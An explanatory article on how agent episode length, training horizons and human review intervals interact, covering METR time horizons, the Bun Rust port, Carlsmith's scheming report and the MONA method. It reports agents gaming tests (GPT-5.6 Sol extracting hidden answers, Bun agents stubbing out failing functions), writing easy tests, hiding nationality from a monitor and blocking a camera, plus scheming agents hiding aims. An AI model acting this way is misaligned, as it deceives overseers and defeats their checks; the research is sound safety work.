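# Agent episode length and human review load in chained agent systems

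## Episodes, handoffs and review checkpoints

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that runs in a loop with tools. The model receives an instruction, takes an action such as opening a file or running a program, and uses the result to produce the next action. It continues until it signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit on time or text. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and AI researchers use them to launch and monitor experiments. Some of these jobs take many hours, and whoever assigns one must decide how long the agent may work before a person reviews the result.

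An episode is one bounded run of an agent, from its instructions to its handoff, which is the set of files, notes and program state it leaves for the next run. A chain is a sequence of episodes in which each starts from the previous one's handoff. The handoff matters because a language model works only from the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, and a new run usually begins with a fresh window. If an agent discovers that the test server needs a restart every hour and leaves no note of it, the agent in the next episode has to discover it again.

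A checkpoint is a point between episodes where a person reviews the work before the chain continues. The review interval is the hours of agent work between consecutive checkpoints, and the review load is the total time people spend on a chain's checkpoints. In the simplest chains, a person reviews the work at every handoff, so the review interval equals the episode length. Other chains, including some of the largest, pass through many handoffs with no person involved.

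### One task in three episodes

In a hypothetical case, a small firm wants its invoicing program, which handles only US dollars, to handle other currencies too. An engineer there splits the job into three episodes of about two hours each.

In the first episode the agent reads the code, changes the database so that every amount carries a currency, and writes a design note. It hands over the changed database, the note, and a list of the 31 places in the program that add up or print amounts. At the first checkpoint the engineer reads the note and notices that it gives every currency two decimal places, though the Japanese yen has none and the Kuwaiti dinar has three. She spends twenty minutes correcting the note and the one database table that depends on it, then starts the second episode.

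The agent starts the second episode fresh from the corrected note and the list. It rewrites the calculations in 29 of the 31 places and runs the program's tests. It then hands over the new code, the test results and a question about the last two places. These belong to the tax report, and the files don't specify which day's exchange rate applies there. At the second checkpoint the engineer reads the code, accepts it, and adds the answer to the notes. In the third episode the agent finishes the tax report and changes the layout of the invoices. The engineer then reviews the finished program before customers get it. This final review also takes her time, so the review counts below include it.

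Without the first checkpoint, the mistake about decimal places would have gone into all 31 locations, and either the engineer would have found it at the end or a customer in Tokyo would have found it.

She had four options each time. She could accept the work, and the next episode would start from the handoff as it stood. She could send it back, and the agent would repeat the episode with her objections in its instructions, which would take another two hours of agent time and another review. She could correct the work herself, as she did with the yen, which is quick when the error is small but expensive when it is not, since her hour costs far more than the agent's. Or she could stop the chain, which is the right choice if the work so far shows that the task was a bad idea, or if the agent has done something outside its instructions, such as copying customer records to an outside server,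 and somebody has to find out why before any agent continues.

### Two lengths that share a name

"Episode length" has different meanings in training and deployment. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task, a scoring procedure rewards the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. An episode in training is the span of behaviour that the reward covers. In deployment, episode length is the time an agent runs on a real job before a person looks at its work.

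An agent's runs in deployment can be longer or shorter than its training episodes. A company can leave an agent running all night although its developer trained it on half-hour tasks, or stop it every hour for review although the training tasks lasted three days. Hourly reviews would limit how much work could go wrong before anyone noticed, but they would not undo whatever the three-day tasks had taught the agent about working towards distant results. Shorter training episodes limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning, so a manager who shortens deployment runs to restrict planning needs to know how the developer trained the model, which customers usually do not know.

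### How much work agents can do alone

The useful length of an episode depends on how large a task an agent can finish without help. The most widely quoted figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records their times. It then runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

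A time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns against reading it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person eight hours may take an agent only an hour or two. Anyone estimating an episode length from a time horizon has to account for this difference in speed.

The horizons have grown very fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists about four minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). He notes that METR's confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's suite has too few hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours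 unreliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same test setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to The Decoder, estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts, and METR did not endorse any of these values.

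On 20 November 2026 METR published new measurements from a suite with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on them. It asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

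Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for the systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Equal steps on METR's chart therefore don't represent equal steps in difficulty, at least in that range, so a steady doubling of time horizons is easy to misread.

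Agents succeed less often on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates for research tasks inside OpenAI. Between March and October, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Read as a time horizon, these figures would amount to a few hours at most, far short of a working week. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but METR itself would expect a gap in this direction. Its standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic check of the answer, and its human times come from people who are new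 to the problem, an easier standard to meet than an employee who knows the project.

### Fifty workflows and one engineer

Agents can nevertheless complete very large jobs when someone divides the work well. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, used agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 workflows over 11 days, with about 64 agents working at the peak and Sumner as the only engineer monitoring them. A workflow here is a script that starts agents, passes work between them and repeats until a list of tasks is empty.

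The handoffs were mostly files. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's model, how to carry Zig's patterns over into Rust, and Claude wrote the result into a porting guide. A workflow then traced how long each piece of data in the program must stay in memory and recorded this in a table for later agents. Sumner read over these documents himself and tried the translation on three files before running the agents on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two more looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. In the workflows' review step, agents saw only the code changes, not the reasoning of the agent that wrote them.

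The work went wrong several times. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing a copy of the code began to interfere with each other's unsaved work, and Sumner had to rewrite their instructions. Later, with about 16,000 compiler errors to clear, some agents replaced the failing functions with empty ones so that the program would compile without doing its job. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the practice stopped within a few hours. In both cases he fixed the process that produced the code and left the agents to redo the code.

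No person could have reviewed every handoff. The port added just over a million lines in 11 days, or about 3,800 an hour, day and night. Sumner watched the workflows' output, read much of the Rust code alongside the Zig, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. Before merging, he confirmed that Bun's test suite had passed on all platforms and that the tests had actually run. The team has fixed all 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port but not after it). One came from a check that runs in every Zig build but that Rust leaves out of release builds. The check included a function call that the program needed, so the bug appeared in release builds but not in debug builds.

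This is one man's account of his own project, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used. His estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is a guess. Bun also had a test suite of a kind few projects have. It contained over a million checks and was written in a different language from the code being translated, so the same tests worked on both the old program and the new one. A project without such tests would need far more human reading at its checkpoints.

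### What a shorter interval costs

Most teams are closer to the invoicing firm than to Bun, and for them review soon becomes the bottleneck. A product executive at the software company Gearset, writing in TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*, imagines a team whose agents increase the number of changes needing review from ten to forty. The team is not necessarily four times as productive, because work that used to wait to be written may now just wait to be reviewed.

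The interval between reviews determines how long the review queue gets. Halving the interval doubles the number of reviews, but the reviewer has less to read each time and sees each error sooner, when less work depends on it. Part of each review takes the same time regardless of how much work there is to check, because the reviewer has to open the files, recall the task, get the program running and write down a verdict. Longer intervals reduce the total time spent on these steps but give errors more hours to spread.

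An invented job puts numbers on this, and every later calculation uses the same one.

| Quantity in the invented example | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Length of the task | 40 agent-hours |
| Agent cost | $10 per agent-hour |
| Reviewer's time | $100 per hour |
| Fixed review cost | 15 minutes per review ($25) |
| Per-item review cost | 2 minutes of reading per agent-hour of work (about $3.33) |
| Error rate | on average one error per 20 agent-hours |

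The agent's work costs $400 and contains two errors on average. Reading all of it takes 80 minutes, however often it is reviewed, and each review adds a fixed 15 minutes. With a review every eight hours, there are five reviews and the review load is 2 hours 35 minutes, which costs about $258. With a review every four hours, there are ten reviews and the load rises to 3 hours 50 minutes, or about $383. With a review every hour, the load is 11 hours 20 minutes and costs about $1,133, nearly three times as much as the agent's work.

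## How a shorter episode limits an agent's planning horizon

If the only goal were to minimize review, the hypothetical 40-hour job should run from start to finish with a single review at the end. Two reasons to stop earlier are that errors can spread and that the agent's training may have taught it to plan too far ahead. Rewarding an agent for results several days away teaches it to plan for those results, and its supervisors may be unable to tell that some of the plans it learns are bad. An agent's planning horizon is the length of time over which its training rewards the consequences of its actions. Shorter training episodes shorten this horizon, but only under certain conditions, which chaining episodes together can easily violate.

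### What the reward can reach

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards, defines an episode as the period after an action beyond which training does not penalise a model for ignoring consequences. This limit exists because, in reinforcement learning, a consequence that arrives after the training procedure has adjusted the model cannot have influenced that adjustment. Training therefore cannot penalise the model for ignoring that consequence, however much the designers care about it. If training runs from January to July, no episode can be longer than six months, and most will be far shorter because the reward comes sooner.

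Suppose a developer trains an agent to collect gold coins and counts them after ten minutes. Training pushes the agent towards whatever collects the most coins in ten minutes. Giving up coins now to have more tomorrow lowers the reward, so training discourages it. If the developer counts the coins after a month instead, neglecting the third week lowers the reward, so training pushes the agent to plan that far ahead.

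A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the episode for which training rewards the agent. Carlsmith cares about such goals because the behaviour he fears, an agent hiding its aims now to pursue them later, depends on them. An agent with no interest in anything after the episode would gain nothing by hiding its aims. But the absence of beyond-episode goals is less reassuring when episodes are long. In a month-long episode, an agent that wants only its reward would have a reason to help seize control of the reward process if doing so could increase its reward within the month.

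### Which episode the training actually has

Carlsmith uses "incentivised episode" for the span that training actually covers, and "intuitive episode" for whatever unit the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The two often coincide, because designers tend to give the reward at the end of the unit and then reset the environment. When they don't, designers who rely on the label are wrongly reassured that training covers only that unit.

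Carlsmith describes a test by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent each day either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. An agent trained only on rewards within the day would learn to take the point. Agents trained with simple policy gradients, a method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them, did learn to take it. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, gave mixed results. Of the five agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces, three learned to take the point and two gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the designers had set Q-learning to ignore rewards on future days. The likely cause is that an agent that usually gives also usually starts its day with a gift, so Q-learning counts the points from yesterday's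 giving as reward for giving today.

Selection outside the main training loop can have a similar effect. If a developer trains a thousand agents on a hundred games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, the process favours agents that sacrificed earlier games for that one. Carlsmith expects this pressure to be much weaker than that of the training updates themselves. He also warns against editing the reward for an old episode, since an agent could then learn to care about its score long after the episode ends. He says his understanding of some of these cases is hazy, and he recommends experiments as well as a close reading of the training procedure. A company's statement that it trains on four-hour episodes is therefore weak evidence about its agents' planning horizon until someone has checked what can affect the reward.

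### Keeping the limit across a chain

A chain of short episodes has a short planning horizon only if the developer doesn't reward any episode for what later episodes achieve, and whoever approves an episode's work judges it at the handoff, without waiting to see what it leads to.

Suppose the invented 40-hour job consists of ten four-hour episodes. In the first, the agent writes the tests that the finished code will have to pass, and it can make them thorough or easy. The reviewer slightly prefers the thorough tests but can't see everything the easy ones leave out. The scores below are also invented.

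| Tests written in the first episode | Reviewer's score at the first checkpoint | Finished code's score on those tests | Sum over the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

If the first episode's reward is only its review score, training favours thorough tests over easy ones, 0.9 to 0.8. If the developer rewards the agent for the whole chain, training favours easy tests, 1.8 to 1.5. The reviewer's scores are the same in both cases, but in the second, a result 36 agent-hours later also counts towards the first episode's reward, so the agent learns to prepare for it. This extends the planning horizon from four hours to 40, although the chain still has ten episodes and ten reviews.

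Long-horizon training commonly works in the second way. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a paper on how training methods assign credit to earlier actions, describes trainers spreading one final score over every decision in a run, which changes many actions at once without identifying the ones that mattered. The signal also gets noisier as runs get longer, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, says this is why researchers also want to score intermediate steps. Scoring the steps does not shorten the horizon by itself. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which maximising the sum of the step scores leads to the same actions as maximising the final outcome. If the developer adds up the scores from ten checkpoints and trains on the total, the agent still has one 40-hour episode.

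The second condition is easy to break by accident. A reviewer may put off scoring a design until the next episode's tests have run, or lower a score when a bug turns up a week later. A delay in review can also lengthen the episode. If the agent finishes on Friday, its program runs all weekend, and the reviewer scores it on Monday by what the program did, the reward reflects three days of consequences. The reviewer can avoid this by scoring a copy saved on Friday.

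The reviewer may consider earlier handoffs. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning*, a score that depends only on the latest record can miss earlier evidence that changes the value of an action, so a reviewer at the fifth checkpoint should know what the first four handoffs contained. The reviewer may also make predictions, because a prediction made on Friday can't depend on what happens on Saturday.

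### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method based on the same two conditions, and tested it at Google DeepMind. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward for something its designers did not want by combining steps that would not have earned it separately. Overseers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but MONA is meant to work even when the overseer never notices.

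Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent in state s to choose the action a that maximises r(s, a) + V(s′), where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from the next state onwards. MONA replaces V(s′) with A(s, a), the approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps the rest of the task. Foresight then comes from the overseer's judgement. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of the agent's incentives, that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval but not later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control both. The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

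MONA was tested in three experiments, each designed to allow a multi-step hack. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The prompt told the agent it was a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, with ten training runs for each. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write simple tests that its own code could easily pass, so it earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

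In the second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the training data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

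The third experiment was a small grid game in which the agent scores one point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one block can score twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. Agents with short horizons pushed in one block as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval signal, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, though at moderate noise some horizons still gave good performance without camera blocking.

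In the loan task, the researchers also tried replacing the overseer's judgement with an outcome. A frozen copy of the model, which training no longer changed, finished the task from the agent's summary, and the result served as the approval. The hack came back: the agent again hid nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy picked it up. A chain that scores each episode by letting another model finish the job would have the same weakness, even if that model were never trained in the process.

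### What MONA costs, and what came after

Almost by definition, MONA earns less measured reward than ordinary training. This is the method's purpose when the reward is wrong, but a loss when the reward is right. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol and which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds the best policy with ideal approval, and that it does at least as well as an expert when approval comes from the expert's own value estimates. How much a real agent loses depends on how good the approval is.

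MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still have copied the expected answers into its code. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise choosing the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, while keeping it well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. Each step in their experiments was a single response or a single move in a game. If a chain treats a four-hour episode as one step, the agent could still carry out the kind of hacking they found within those four hours.

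MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. In a small example from the paper, an agent looking one step ahead gets 91 points and an agent looking two steps ahead gets −91, so performance doesn't always improve with a longer horizon. An agent can also carry out the first half of a hack without planning the rest, if that half scores well by itself. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems and thought better monitoring should come first.

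Follow-up work seems thin. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid game and extends it to learned approval, in response to the worry that MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until MONA amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. To reduce flattery in chatbots, Liang and colleagues (2025), whom Farquhar and colleagues discuss, show raters the simulated consequences of an answer before they score it, so that the model gains less from telling people what they want to hear. This helps with a single-step problem but brings back the dependence on outcomes that MONA excludes. Farquhar and colleagues would keep approval based on foresight and deal with flattery some other way.

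The experiments show convincingly that the same rewards can produce a hack under one training horizon and not under another. But they cover only two-step tasks and a toy game, all built to contain the hack, and it is unknown how well the method would work on agents that run for hours.

### The boundary and the review

An agent's reward for an episode doesn't count anything that happens after the episode ends, and an episode can end without a person present. A review finds errors and, during training, can supply the approval. Either can happen without the other, though people tend to treat them as one thing because they often happen at the same time. An agent trained on three-day tasks keeps its three-day planning horizon even under hourly review. An agent trained on one-hour episodes with a careless approver would have a one-hour horizon, but its work might be poor.

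Short training episodes are compatible with less frequent human review in deployment. Farquhar and colleagues allow the approval at each episode boundary in training to come from a model of human preferences, hand-written rules, or another AI system instead of a person, provided the approval doesn't use the outcome. In deployment, reviews don't change the model, so skipping some of them doesn't lengthen the planning horizon it learned in training. This holds only while the developer keeps deployment results out of training. If the developer later rewards the model according to whether customers kept the finished program, the customers' decisions become part of the episode.

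A manager could run the hypothetical 40-hour job as ten episodes, using an agent trained on four-hour episodes, and review the work only after every second one. The planning horizon would stay at four hours, and the reviews would cost about $258, instead of $383 for reviewing after every episode. But an error made at a random moment would wait an average of four agent-hours for the next review instead of two, and at every other handoff the next episode would build on unreviewed work.

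Besides adding handoffs, training on short episodes can make an agent worse at long tasks. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that agents trained with a short limit on interactions often stopped early in evaluation, even when allowed to continue for much longer. Training with a limit of 20 interactions was slower and noisier, but the resulting agents did better on complex tasks that required exploration. *h1* (2025) trained a model on chains of school mathematics problems, lengthening the chains in stages, and the model did better than others trained with the same amount of computation but without the stages. The paper concludes that improving accuracy on single steps may not be enough, and that performing well on long problems requires training on them. A manager who doesn't want the model to develop a long planning horizon may have to accept an agent that is worse at long tasks, and compensate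 with clearer instructions and better handoffs.

### Long-range goals from short training

The most serious objection to the idea that shorter episodes limit an agent's planning horizon is that training can produce goals it never directly selected for. Carlsmith raises this objection to his own argument. Evolution has run for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for effects a trillion years from now, yet some people care about the far future. Similarly, an agent trained to collect coins in ten-minute episodes may come to want coins with no time limit, because both goals earn the same reward in training. Goals may not have time limits by default. An agent given five minutes for a mathematics problem doesn't necessarily stop caring about it when the time is up.

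An agent that acts on a beyond-episode goal usually gets less reward. Carlsmith imagines a mathematics agent that spends its five-minute episode writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, for which it would get a low reward. Developers can look for such goals by offering the agent a choice between some coins now and more coins after the episode ends, then training against the second choice. This test works while the agent doesn't understand that it is in training, but an agent that does understand might choose the coins now to protect its goal from being changed.

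Training might also produce a long-range goal because such a goal gives the agent a motive to score well. A short-range goal would have to become a long-range one through a series of tiny changes, each of which improved the reward. Carlsmith doubts that slightly longer-lasting curiosity would improve the reward, though he doesn't rule out that training could produce a long-range goal this way. He compares the problem to taking a man who wants to spend the evening with his family and making him devoted to the distant future with a tiny adjustment to his brain.

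Short episodes aren't much safer than long ones when it comes to goals that extend beyond the episode. The basic argument against expecting such goals is that training doesn't reward them and penalises any sacrifice made for them, and this applies as well to a month as to five minutes. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because they give an agent practice in reasoning about distant consequences, but he calls part of this a very hazy intuition. Cutting the training episode from eight hours to four reduces the direct pressure to plan, but nobody knows how much it reduces the chance of a goal that outlasts the episode.

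The approval itself may make long-term goals more likely. Carlsmith describes how a company could give an AI system such goals without waiting years for results, by rewarding short-term behaviour that looks likely to lead to the long-term result. MONA's approval works in a similar way. The reward still depends only on the short episode, but the agent may learn to care about the company's profit in three years, and the person scoring it may fail to notice that its way of making a profit does harm elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues would answer that the agent's foresight then follows plans the overseer understands. That addresses the worry about incomprehensible plans better than Carlsmith's worry about what the agent comes to want. A reviewer who asks whether the design note is correct and whether the tests cover the cases is probably less likely to instil long-term goals than one who asks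 whether the project will succeed.

Carlsmith also thinks a lot of valuable work doesn't require long-term goals. His example is a person who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year but doesn't know how. An AI system that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion could still get them to that goal, if they can recognise a good next step.

### Plans in the handoff notes

Handoff notes carry plans from one episode to the next. In the invoicing job, the agent in the third episode follows the notes' instruction to finish the tax report, and a reviewer approves the work partly because it follows the notes. A chain can therefore pursue a 40-hour plan although no reward covers more than four hours. This makes chains useful, but it also means that later episodes can follow a bad plan from an early note. Carlsmith expects that agents built around language models may take their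 goals mainly from the text that users give them, and that such agents could behave deceptively even if training had not taught them a long-range goal.

In the loan experiment, the summary passed from the first step to the second looked clean to the monitor but still carried the nationality. The agent learned to hide information when the first step's reward depended on later results, but not under MONA. A chain that keeps the two conditions gives the agent no reason to learn to hide a plan in its notes, but a plan can still get into the notes some other way, for example from a web page the agent read or a goal it already had. Only the review can catch that, so the reviewer has to read the notes as well as the product.

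### The experiment still to be done

The obvious test is to train copies of one model on the same kind of work with different episode lengths and measure how far into the future each copy's goals reach. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The grid game in MONA comes closest because it varies the horizon and counts reward hacks, but it doesn't use a language model and only measures behaviour within one game.

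Other work varies the length of training but doesn't measure how much weight an agent gives to later outcomes. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained on recorded runs of different lengths, with settings labelled from 4K to 16K. Agents at the shortest setting gave up too soon. Agents at the longest setting kept working on problems they had already solved and sometimes broke their solutions. On one task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and the 16K agent in three. These results measure persistence, and an agent can persist at its current task without giving weight to what happens long afterwards. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies ability, specifically whether agents that have learned to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones.

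Methods for making the missing measurement may already exist. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave language models choices between sooner and later rewards, adapted from experiments on people, and found that some favoured the future when choosing for themselves as AI decision makers. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found a direction in the internal activity of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that corresponds to short-term against long-term choices. By pushing the activity along that direction, they could make the model more or less willing to wait for a larger sum of money. Applying such tests to copies of a model trained on 30-minute, four-hour and three-day episodes would show whether episode length had changed the preference.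 Choosing between sums of money on a questionnaire is quite different from pursuing a goal through a job, so the test would also need tasks in which the agent can give up reward now for a result after the episode ends.

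## Measuring the agent's error rate and the cost of a review

The choice of review interval, within the limit set by the planning horizon, depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how long a person takes to check its work. Agent failure rates are widely published but hard to apply to a particular team's tasks. Data on review time is harder to find, so most teams will have to measure their own.

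### The half-life model

The simplest assumption is that an agent is equally likely to make an error in every hour it works, whatever happened in the hours before. If β is the expected number of errors per agent-hour, the chance that a run of t hours contains no error is e^(−βt). In the invented 40-hour job β is 0.05, so a one-hour run is free of errors 95% of the time, a four-hour run 82% and an eight-hour run 67%. The whole job has a 14% chance of containing no error. The chance falls to one half at a run length of ln 2 / β, called the half-life, which here is just under 14 agent-hours.

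*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies this idea to METR's measurements. It suggests that a long task is a string of subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The result is the same whether an hour's work is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

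If this is right, an agent's 50% horizon determines its success rate at any task length. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. He did not run a formal comparison and said that someone should.

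METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so an error that the agent repairs doesn't count, and three fatal errors count the same as one. In the invented job, β counts every error left for a reviewer to find.

### The test against METR's horizons

If an agent's error rate is constant, its 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord had data for, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he thought was close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reports that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant rate would make them only about three times shorter.

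The gap was much wider for Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's original suite of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to about 20 hours, but even at the bottom of that interval the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. METR (2026) says a correction to its fitting procedure cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which would not close the gap either.

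The 27-minute figure is also a weak measurement. METR (2026) points out that its fitted curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. If a model improves on very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even if the model is no worse at short tasks. Opus 4.5 did best on long tasks, so this may explain part of its low figure.

In January, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when the risk of failure changes over time. The chance of success at length t is e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones,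 and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which puts κ at about 0.6 for most agents. With that value, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is closer to METR's measurement than the constant-rate prediction.

If the error rate falls during a task and each new episode returns the agent to the higher starting rate, a chain of short episodes would produce more failures than one long run. With κ at 0.6, ten four-hour episodes would produce about 2.5 times as many failures as one 40-hour run. With a constant rate, the two would produce the same number.

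### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The measured failure rate can also fall as tasks get longer even if the agent's rate on each kind of task is constant. In another invented example, half of a firm's tasks are easy, with one failure per ten hours, and half are hard, with two failures per hour. The agent completes 52% of the one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then give 27% for the two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 42% because it still succeeds at most of the easy ones. Its 50% horizon is 67 minutes and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes, where a single rate would predict 22. Someone who fitted one curve to all the tasks would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

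METR's data contain such a mixture. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian found that human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for tasks of between two and 30 minutes.

The mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the 80% horizon very sensitive to the statistical method. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis by Jonas Moss, models the spread in difficulty explicitly. For the newest model in the data, probably Opus 4.5, it estimates an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task and about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length. METR's own figure on its newer suite was 42 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop METR's method, replied that METR fits its curve to easy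 and hard tasks together, so its figure already reflects much of the spread. A statistician who works with METR suspected that the 5-minute estimate was too low because the reanalysis treats guessed human times as if they were measured.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve, however well measured, cannot prove that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. In Zhao's model, if the 80% horizon on a METR-type curve is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate must be rising. If the ratio is below a quarter, as it is for Opus 4.5, the rate may be falling, constant or rising. In one simulation, each task had a constant failure rate that differed from task to task, yet a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, lower than the value that persuaded Ord.

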